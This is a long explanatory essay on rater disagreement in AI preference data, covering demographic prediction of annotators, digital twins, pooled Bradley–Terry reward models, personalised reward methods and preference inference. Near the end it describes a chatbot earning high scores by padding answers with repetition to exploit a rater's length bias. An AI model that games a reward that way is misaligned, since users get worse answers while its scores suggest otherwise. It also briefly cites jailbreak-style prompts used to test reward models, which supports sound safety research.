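Demographics didn't help the model predict new annotators, which suggests that it hadn't learned how groups judge. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that it was using rare combinations of demographic traits to identify individuals. In their data on how intimate tweets sound, for example, only one annotator was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less. If his description appears often enough in training, a model can learn his rating habits without learning anything about Pacific Islanders in general.

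To check this, they separated annotators with a unique demographic profile from those with a common one, such as the 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. Demographics improved predictions most for annotators with unique profiles and did not consistently improve them for those with common profiles.

Some of the datasets may have been too small to reveal group differences. For chatbot safety, the model learned from only 86 annotators before it was tested on new ones, which left few people in each group. But demographics barely helped for tweet sentiment either, where the model learned from 1,036 annotators. A more serious limitation is that the four traits did not include political views, which helped predict judges' severity in the 1981 survey.

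### The ecological fallacy

Demographic groups can differ on average even when knowing someone's group says little about that person. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose six annotators each label the same 100 comments:

| | Comments labelled toxic | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Older annotators | 20, 50, 80 | 50 |
| Younger annotators | 10, 40, 70 | 40 |

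The older annotators label ten more comments toxic on average than the younger ones, but the younger annotator is stricter in three of the nine possible older-younger pairs. Guessing the overall average of 45 for everyone gives an average error of 21.7 comments. Guessing each person's group average reduces the error only to 20, because age explains 4 percent of the variance between these annotators. Predictions based on a sample of each person's own labels would be far more accurate, since the sample would quickly distinguish someone who labels 20 comments toxic from someone who labels 80.

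*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group information improves a model that already represents each annotator individually. The study used 5,002 annotators from the same toxicity data as Gordon and colleagues. The basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, a third version had the same group layers but assigned annotators to them at random.

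The real groups did no better than the random ones. On women's labels, for example, the average F1 score was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups. None of the differences in the study was statistically significant. Demographics may still help when a model has no other information about a person, but this experiment did not test that case.

### Evidence from safety ratings

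Chatbot safety seems a promising place to look for group differences. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings from a deliberately diverse set of people, because earlier work had neglected how populations differ in their views of safety. Raters read a conversation and say whether the chatbot's last response is unsafe for any reason. In one part of the data, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The other part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question, according to *SimBench* (2025).

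Raters of the 350 conversations disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24. Yet Xu and colleagues found that demographics were less strongly related to ratings here than in their other four datasets. They measured this by the largest coefficient in a regression of ratings on demographic traits. This measure is rough, and it is bound to be smaller here because safety is rated on a three-point scale and the other tasks on five-point scales. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be between people with similar demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues used the same conversations as one of their five tasks, and demographics did not help predict new raters' ratings there either. Neither study compared American raters with Indian ones, who may differ more.

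### The case for richer demographic profiles

Zhang and Çöltekin argue that earlier studies used too few traits. Their 2026 model uses seven or eight, including political ideology, sexuality, and either parenthood or both income and religion. It turns each annotator's traits into a vector. Training moves the vectors of people who gave a text the same label closer together and those of people who disagreed further apart, so the model learns which traits go with different judgments.

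They tested it on hate speech data and on the same toxicity data as the 2023 study. The F1 scores below are for finding individual "hate speech" or "toxic" labels. I added the score from giving every comment that label.

| | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Text, with a separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and traits, simplest version | 0.687 | 0.616 |
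| Text and traits, new method | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Same label for every comment | 0.598 | 0.618 |

The rise from 0.415 to 0.725 is weaker evidence that demographics help than it looks, because the text-only model did little better than picking comments at random. When it predicted "hate speech", it was right 43.8 percent of the time, and 42.6 percent of all the test labels were "hate speech". On toxicity the figures were 45.3 and 44.7 percent. This model had learned from majority labels, whereas the others learned from individual ones. A text-only model trained on individual labels would be a fairer baseline and would probably leave a much smaller gap.

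The traits may also have identified individual annotators again. Almost every annotator in the hate speech test, and about two-thirds of those in the toxicity test, had also appeared in the training data. Seven or eight traits identify people more precisely than the four in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 study.

Zhang and Çöltekin have a good objection to the 2023 study. Its annotators had labelled only about 22 comments each, which is very little for training a separate output layer for each annotator, so its basic model may have been too weak to benefit from any added information. The objection doesn't apply to the 2025 study, in which all annotators shared one model. Work by Fleisig and colleagues, which the 2025 study cites, also favours demographics. Adding them to the text improved predictions, while adding ID numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone.

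A better test would train two versions of the same model on individual ratings. One version would receive only the text, and the other would also receive a rich set of annotator traits, including political views. Both would be tested only on annotators who were not in the training data.

### Accuracy and retest consistency

Annotators' inconsistency limits how accurately their answers can be predicted, as it does for judges. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators were inconsistent about 25 percent of the time across four tasks. Suppose someone answering yes-or-no questions departs from their usual answer with probability p each time. Two answers to the same question then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 25 percent when p is about 15 percent. The best possible predictor, which always gives the person's usual answer, would then be right about 85 percent of the time.

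Researchers who simulate people often report relative accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by how often people repeat their own answers. A model at that ceiling would have a relative accuracy of 85/75, or 113 percent, so 100 percent is not the maximum.

Relative accuracy can also make a poor model look good. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other matters. They built a "digital twin" of each person by putting most of that person's answers into a language model's prompt, then had the model predict the rest. Each prediction scored 1 if exactly right and 0 if as far off as possible, with partial credit in between.

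The twins scored 71.7 percent, and people who repeated the survey about two weeks or more later scored 81.7 percent. Dividing the first score by the second gives the twins a relative accuracy of 88 percent. But random guessing scored 59.2 percent, a relative accuracy of 72 percent, so the twins closed 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

Some of the errors came from the language model's own tendencies. About 45 percent of the participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk. Only 4 percent of their twins refused it.

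### Simulating people from interviews

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected more personal material. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. A language model predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions from different kinds of information. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the material in the prompt.

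The first version of the study reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent for interviews. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and gives these results. The last column measures how far accuracy moves from the level reached by guessing the most common answer towards the level of people's consistency with their own answers.

| Information about the person | Correct (%) | Relative accuracy (%) | Share of the distance covered (%) |
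|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 76 | 5 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 | 87 | 50 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| Person's own retest | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

Predictions that used demographics scored about one percentage point higher than predictions that treated everyone alike. Fine-tuning helped only a little. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, and on new people it scored 62.2 percent with demographics and 75.2 percent with interviews and survey answers. The study predicted survey answers rather than ratings of text, but the model could not use traits to recognize people from its training data.

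A shorter interview would have given much of the benefit. The interview model still scored 67.1 percent after Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript. Part of its success is retrieval, since the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the questions. They give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

### When a personal record stops helping

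The results were much weaker when the Twin-2K-500 participants were given entirely new tasks. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation. The studies compared each person's answers with those of a twin that had more than 500 of that person's earlier answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
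|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The long record did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics, but it did improve the correlation. Accuracy here depends on how close each prediction is to the person's answer, while the correlation depends on whether predictions are higher for people who give higher answers.

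In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, and a twin predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the twin correctly predicts which person feels less in control. A developer who wants to identify the stricter of two raters needs high correlation, while one who wants their exact scores needs high accuracy.

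The twins also resembled each other too much. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 measures. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a language model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Newer language models did not solve the problem.

In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, simulations given a person's interviews and survey answers agreed with that person more often than a model that knew nothing about them did. One likely reason is that the survey questions were closer to the material in the prompt. Someone's views on religion and family help predict their other views on those subjects, but a personality test may not help much in predicting how they react to a hiring algorithm.

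Park and colleagues found a similar limit in games where participants divided real money. Predictions from interviews and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. When participants were retested, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible, but two-hour interviews about their lives did not help the model make them. For an annotator, the most closely related evidence available is usually their earlier labels on the same task.

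## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Annotators' earlier labels help predict their later ones, but a pooled reward model's training data don't record who gave which label. The data still contain the differences between raters, and the effect of those differences depends on whether they are in level, pattern or occasion.

### Rater terms in the Bradley–Terry formula

Write rater h's reaction to response x as a sum:

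reaction = r(x) + level of h + pattern of h for x + occasion

When h compares x with y, only the difference between the two reactions matters. The level is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(h prefers x to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y) + pattern of h for x − pattern of h for y)

A rater who thinks every chatbot answer is poor makes the same choices between answers as a lenient colleague with the same tastes, because her severity lowers both scores equally and cancels out. Pattern differences, meaning differences in which answers raters favor, do change the choices. Suppose x leads y by one point in the shared reward, so a typical rater picks x 73 percent of the time. If rater h likes x two points less than others do, relative to y, she picks it only 27 percent of the time.

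The logistic function already allows for a fixed amount of random variation. Raters who vary more than this make choices closer to 50–50, which weakens the preference the model learns. When two responses differ by two points, the formula gives a rater an 88 percent chance of picking the better one. If her judgments vary twice as much as the formula allows, she picks it 73 percent of the time and the model fits a gap of one point. That smaller gap could mean either that the responses are nearly equal or that the rater is inconsistent, and the model can't distinguish the two.

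Absolute scores are different, because the level stays in. Suppose two raters score three responses out of ten:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Rater 2 | – | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Average after correction | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The raw averages put y and z level, although the only person who saw both preferred y. Rater 2 gave y two points more than rater 1 did, so the correction adds one point to rater 1's scores and takes one from rater 2's. A statistical model does the same thing by giving each rater an intercept:

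score = r(response) + intercept of h + error

As with the calibration of conference reviewers, this works only if raters score some of the same responses or receive responses at random. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses intercepts of this kind to analyse ratings from 0 to 100. Developers can also convert each rater's scores into comparisons between the responses that rater scored, which removes the rater's level without estimating it.

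### How pooling can overrule a majority

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Each rater is certain of their ranking, and raters compare all three pairs equally often.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first (%) | Pooled model's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60 | 42 |
| A or C | 60 | 78 |
| B or C | 100 | 82 |

Raters prefer response A to B in 60 percent of comparisons, A to C in 60 percent, and B to C in all of them. On average, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, B wins 70 percent and C wins 20 percent. The fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. One number per response can't reproduce all three preference percentages, and B's unanimous wins over C raise its reward above A's. A chatbot trained to earn the highest reward would therefore give response B, even though A beats both B and C.

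In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this happens in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity in a pooled model. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

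B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40 percent of raters rank A last. But A would win without C, which every rater ranks below B. A also wins if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. A developer can therefore change the winner by adding a weak response or sampling the pairs differently, without any rater changing their mind.

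Raters can also change the result by lying. If more than a third of A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls below 60 percent and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is a known weakness of the Borda count. The incentive matters most when raters know how developers will use their answers and care about the result.

### What comparisons leave out

A choice between two responses doesn't show how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users each lose one point from seeing the information and 20 percent each gain ten. Including it raises the average by 1.2 points, but 80 percent of users would choose the response that leaves it out.

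More data of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them. The pooled model does rank them correctly when the hidden differences between raters are independent and equally spread for every response. That assumption may be fair when raters differ through carelessness, but it is a poor one for Pell Grants, where they differ over one response in particular.

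People who are less sure of their choices waver more, so comparisons can carry some information about strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this in by giving each person a Bradley–Terry formula of their own:

P(person prefers x to y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

Here u is the person's benefit from a response, between 0 and 1, and β measures how decisively people choose. When β is 5, a person picks a perfect response (u = 1) over a worthless one (u = 0) 99.3 percent of the time. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices describes a "mythical user" who may not resemble any real person.

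Gölz and colleagues then compare the highest possible average benefit with the average benefit a method achieves in the worst case. If β is 5 and each person gives one comparison, every method has some population for which the best possible average is at least 2.5 times the average the method achieves. For large β, the guarantee for a pooled reward model is at least twice as bad as the best available guarantee. It can be far worse when developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original, as they normally do.

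Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote, keeps the best guarantee in both situations. In the example above, it would choose A. These guarantees cover worst cases and do not show how much a typical population loses.

Methods that learn each pair's result separately also need more data than a reward model, which can learn that A is good from its comparison with B and use that when comparing A with C. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives an example in which a single reward describes everyone and the pooled estimate is more accurate for the same number of labels.

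### Predicting a distribution of rewards

One alternative is to predict a range of rewards for each response. The most common version gives each response an average reward μ and a standard deviation s:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic function. A large s means that people disagree about the response, or that something else hidden from the model affects how they judge it.

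Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's input did not include which standard applied. When they trained the model on one half at a time, the response accounted for 89 percent of the variation in rewards for helpfulness and 77 percent for harmlessness. On the combined data this fell to 53 percent, which indicated that the ratings depended on information missing from the input.

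They also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. For a model that predicted a distribution of rewards, the rate was 32 percent when answers were scored by their average reward, but 13 percent when they were scored by the bottom 1 percent of their distribution. With the second scoring method, the model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

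Comparisons can't determine the scale of μ and s, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and +1, a response with an 84 percent chance of clearing the low bar and a 16 percent chance of clearing the high one has a μ of 0 and an s of 1. A response with chances of 69 and 31 percent also has a μ of 0, but its s is 2, which means it divides people twice as much.

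Fang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each comparison. On one standard test, accuracy rose from 71.7 percent for an ordinary reward model to 80.4 percent for a version with the two extra labels. On a second test, it fell from 59.3 to 58.2 percent. The extra labels came from a strong language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the ordinary reward model did not get them. Some of the improvement on the first test may therefore come from DeepSeek's assessment of each response rather than from how the reward model represents disagreement.

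A distribution also doesn't show who is at each end of it, so a developer can use it to see that a response is divisive, but not to choose a different response for each person.

### Inferring a hidden variable for each rater

To serve individuals, a model needs some representation of each one. Variational preference learning infers it from a sample of the person's comparisons:

1. A network called the encoder reads the comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a vector z, which is meant to summarise the person's tastes.
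2. A second network, the decoder, reads a prompt, a response and a value of z, and predicts the reward.
3. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the encoder when its distribution for a person differs from a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone.

The penalty stops the encoder from memorising each person's choices, but it is also lowest when z carries no information about the person. If the decoder can predict most choices from the text alone, training may settle on the same z for everybody. This failure, called posterior collapse, turns the method back into a pooled reward model.

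In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found collapse in every setting they tried on a dataset with four types of user. To address this, they pair each person with an invented opposite who reverses every choice. Training pushes the opposite's average z towards the negative of the person's, so z has to carry information about the choices.

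| | Two types of user (% correct) | Four types of user (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| With invented opposites | 63.7 | 62.2 |

The users in this test were artificial. GPT-4 had scored responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and each "user" always chose the response that scored higher on one particular quality. The gain of about five points shows that the method can recover distinct types when they exist, but real raters may not fall into types at all.

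### Separate weights for each rater

A simpler approach uses the same features for all raters and a separate set of weights for each rater, much like the annotator vectors in the previous section. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn the features from many raters and then freeze them. Adapting the model to a new person then requires estimating only that person's weights.

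Their analysis also shows how to divide a labelling budget. The error in estimating how well a model will do with new people has a variance that depends on

(variation between raters + variation within a rater / n) / m

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of labels from each. Suppose both kinds of variation equal 1 and the budget is 1,000 labels. Ten raters with 100 labels each give 0.101, 100 raters with ten each give 0.011, and 1,000 raters with one each give 0.002. Extra labels from the same ten people can never bring it below 0.1. But a single label reveals almost nothing about an individual's weights, so a developer who wants to model individuals has to accept fewer raters than this formula recommends.

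Sharing features matters because most people give few labels. *PRISM*, a public dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, has about 20 comparisons per person, according to *EXACT* (2026). *EXACT* also trained a separate reward model for each of ten PRISM users. Accuracy was between 50 and 59 percent, depending on the underlying language model. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Developers can also give separate outputs to groups of similar raters. *PrefMoE* (2026) does this with several small networks and a router that selects which ones to use. In simulated robot-control tasks, its advantage over a single network was negligible when the labels came from 10 annotators but substantial when the same number of labels came from 100.

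### Whether personal weights help with real people

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part to measure what the personal part contributed. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's choices, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. Their model predicted about 67 percent of choices correctly, three percentage points more than the reward model they started from. Deleting the personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Personal weights also did not help on PRISM or for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

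They then tried adapting the model to 60 new people. With five comparisons each, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights alone, because the personal weights were fitting noise. With 10, 25 or 50 comparisons, the adapted model was still no more accurate than the shared weights alone.

An earlier method had seemed to do much better on PRISM, but its accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 percent when Eldagla and colleagues found and corrected a formatting error in its published code. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could recognise the rejected response by its punctuation.

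To check that their method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues invented users with known and conflicting tastes. One shared set of weights predicted these users' preferences correctly 52 percent of the time, and personal weights 91 percent. This is good evidence that the method works, but the invented tastes were combinations of the same features that the weights apply to. Those features came from a reward model that other developers had trained to predict preferences in general. If that model discards what real people disagree about, personal weights cannot recover it, and the test with invented users would not reveal the problem.

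Kirk and colleagues retrained the whole language model instead of relying on fixed features. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four chatbots and judge them, without knowing which was which. One was a standard model, one had a description of the participant in its instructions, one was fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices, and one was fine-tuned in the same way but with a short learned code for each participant.

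| | Chosen as best first response (%) | Rating compared with standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 22.0 | 0 |
| Description of the participant | 17.7 | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with personal code | 31.8 | +5.8 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled data. The personal code added about 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant difference. The fine-tuned models also wrote longer answers, which people liked partly for their length. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage more than the personalised model's, so the raw ratings may slightly understate the personal code's benefit.

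### How many labels a person must give

These studies do not give a single number for how many comparisons are needed from each person. *PRISM* had about 20 per person, and personal information helped a little in one experiment and not at all in another. Community Alignment had more than ten times as many per person, and personal information did not help. Researchers often assume that a few dozen comparisons are enough to adapt to someone new. For example, in its tests on summaries of Reddit posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 100 or 150 comparisons from each person in training and 50 from each new person.

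The number of comparisons needed to identify a rater's group depends on how often the groups disagree and how consistently raters answer. Raters who rank A, B, C and those who rank B, C, A differ only on comparisons that include A. If raters give their true preference 75 percent of the time, five such comparisons identify the right group 90 percent of the time. If only one comparison in ten divides the groups, a rater needs to answer about 50 to provide those five, unless every comparison is chosen to divide them.

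### Panels of simulated raters

A developer who can predict individual raters' judgments can also simulate a panel of raters. The model predicts how each member would judge a response, and the developer takes the average or majority judgment, as moderators can with Gordon and colleagues' toxicity model. This makes the panel's membership explicit, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels.

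This works only if the predictions are good. In a parallel experiment, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographics and written statements about values and preferred AI behaviour. It picked the participant's favourite of the four chatbots 40 percent of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32 percent when it held its own, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 percent of the time, though they gave both in one sitting and would probably be less consistent across different days.

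Combined results were much closer to the human ones, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the simulated and human overall scores for the chatbots. But the simulation that read real conversations ranked the two best chatbots in the wrong order, which would have led a developer to the wrong conclusion about personalisation.

Adding more simulated raters would not fix this, because raters running on one language model make many of the same errors. Kirk and colleagues found that the simulated participants were more alike than the real ones and more influenced by a chatbot's position on the screen.

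### Whose judgment to apply

Even if a model predicted every rater perfectly, someone would still have to decide which prediction to use. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this is a question of governance, because a system is always aligned with someone's interests and possibly against someone else's. The rules below give different results in the example with responses A, B and C.

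| Rule | Response chosen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | B | Depends on the other responses and on which pairs raters compare |
| Majority in each pair | A | Gives 40 percent of people their last choice |
| Chosen panel | Depends on the members | Someone must choose them |
| The user's own judgment | A for 60 percent, B for 40 percent | Requires a record of each user |
| Referral to people | Whatever they decide | Slow and expensive |

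**Majority rule** is easy to explain, but it may not produce a winner. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Taking the majority label for each item before training also hides how close the vote was. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that with only three annotators per item, a two-to-one split could be a real difference in standards or one person's misreading.

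Every reward model learns from a chosen panel of raters, even if nobody thought of it that way. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, supplied the human labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models. The choice of panel affects individual labels more than overall scores. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two crowd workers and two experts who judged each item in MultiPref. When the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the pairs still preferred opposite responses 9.2 percent of the time. Both groups produced the same ranking of six chatbots, because most of these differences cancelled out. A reward model learns from the individual labels, so it may not benefit from this cancelling, though Jha did not train one to test this.

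Excluding raters is another way of choosing a panel. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from a stronger and a weaker AI model and keeping labels only from those who usually prefer the stronger model's answers. This removes random clickers, but it could also remove careful raters who prefer the weaker model's style. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency varied gradually, without a separate group of bad annotators, so there may be no natural cutoff for excluding them.

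Barreto and colleagues describe a question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. Any single answer dissatisfies about half of them, but a model that knew each user's preference could satisfy everyone. This is the best case for personalisation, and it depends on the answer affecting only the person who asked.

A model that predicts disagreement can refer the cases it expects people to dispute to human reviewers. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for AI systems that operate computers, three annotators judged each recording and sent their disagreements to senior reviewers. The process took about 800 hours. Referral would take more work for subjective questions. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of its 10,461 comparisons, so referring every such case would mean more than 5,000 decisions. Referral also requires predicting which cases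 people will dispute, and a model given the full text of HealthBench cases could not do that better than chance. Even when referral works, the disputed cases are decided by a panel that someone has to choose.

### One standard or several

Some decisions need one shared standard. If two people ask a chatbot how to make a poison, the answer should not depend on which of them has preferred frank replies in the past, because the potential victims also have a stake in the answer and had no part in the ratings. Outsiders can also read, test and object to a shared standard, and it spares users a lottery like the one the union official faced in 1974.

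Treating raters as one group can also have a statistical advantage. Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a model that distinguishes between them generally needs more data to be as accurate as one that doesn't. Evidence from PRISM and Community Alignment suggests that current methods gain little from modeling people separately on many everyday questions.

But a developer who pools labels is still choosing between raters. Pooling applies the average win rate as a voting rule, usually without anyone having decided to use it. In the Pell Grant example, this rule removes information that a minority badly needs and the majority could easily ignore. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades of chatbot answers would produce a standard that none of them holds.

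Developers could reasonably let users decide matters that mainly affect themselves, such as tone and length, and apply a shared standard where other people could be harmed. Many cases fall in between. A user in distress may prefer a chatbot that never suggests seeing a doctor, and people disagree about whether respecting that preference is kind or negligent. Developers can at least keep each rater's labels and combine them later if needed, because individual labels can't be recovered from an average.

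### What to record about raters

The most useful record is a stable code for each rater, stored with every judgment. Barreto and colleagues note that the code need not identify the person. To separate level, pattern and occasion, developers also need several people to judge some of the same items, and some people to judge the same items twice. It also helps to record each rater's pool, the instructions, the order of the responses and the labels from before any discussion.

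Few public datasets contain the information needed to compare groups of annotators. Jha wanted to make this comparison in four datasets and could do so in only two. HelpSteer2 had combined scores and no codes identifying the annotators. PRISM has these codes, but only one person took part in each conversation, so no two people judged the same response.

Identifying annotators by a code protects them only partly. The code links everything a person has judged, and in datasets like PRISM it also links the questions they typed about religion, politics or their health. Rare combinations of demographic details make a person easier to identify. An employer could also use the record to rank or dismiss annotators who disagree with the majority. France has banned this kind of profiling of judges.

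Kirk and colleagues' participants found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on preferences they had deliberately provided than when it was inferred from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. The average acceptability scores were 74 and 53 on a 100-point scale. Ratings and comparisons are preferences people provide deliberately, and they are also the most useful data for predicting later ratings.

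Many papers do not report how well raters agreed. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share in the whole field could be higher or lower. Some of the tests in these papers also score answers with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater whose agreement could be measured.

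Caban proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be released. Reporting alpha would be a clear improvement, but requiring a minimum could do harm when raters disagree about values. The DICES raters of chatbot safety had an alpha of 0.24, which is below all three minimums. A developer could raise alpha by hiring people who think alike, dropping the disputed conversations, or telling raters which answer to give, but the resulting reward model would contain less information about what people in general consider safe.

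## Telling a rater's biases from a rater's values

Suppose a rater keeps giving low scores to short chatbot answers. She may value detail, which short answers tend to lack, or she may care only about correctness and let length sway her without noticing. Both explanations produce the same scores, so a model trained on those scores predicts her equally well whichever is true.

The difference matters when a developer uses that model to train a chatbot. If the rater values detail, the chatbot should learn to give more of it. But if length sways her, the chatbot can earn high scores by repeating itself, and she will get worse answers by her own standard. The influence of length is a bias here because that standard is correctness. If her employer had told her to ignore length, the employer could also call its influence a bias because it goes against the instructions, even if she sincerely likes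 long answers.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, is how much the person values each possible action. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then a planner and a reward function are a possible explanation whenever

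p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Many pairs fit, in the same way that many pairs of numbers multiply to 12. The first two rows of the table are the explanations most people would consider for our rater. The other three come from Armstrong and Mindermann and fit just as well.

| What she values | How she chooses | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Tries to pick the best, but mistakes length for correctness | She is biased |
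| Detailed answers | Picks the best | She values detail |
| Exactly what she chooses | Picks the best | She never makes a mistake |
| The opposite of what she chooses | Picks the worst | She is always wrong |
| Nothing | Makes the same choices whatever she values | She has habits but no values |

Any reward function fits the behaviour π, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

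More data would not help, because the argument holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The same problem would remain with a reward model that had reached the prediction ceiling. Even if we learned that the rater gives high scores to answers padded with repetition, we could not tell from her scores whether she is biased or simply likes repetition.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

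Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue in four steps that this fails here:

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can run them to get the behaviour. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
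2. The last three explanations in the table need only a description of the behaviour plus a line or two, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever she chooses". They are about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. These details make the explanation longer.
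4. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length. "She wants correct answers and tries to pick them" is about as simple as "she hates correct answers and tries to pick what she hates".

If describing the behaviour took 1,000 lines, the odd explanations might take 1,002, the sensible one 1,200 and its reverse 1,201. Choosing the simplest explanation would mean choosing one of the odd ones.

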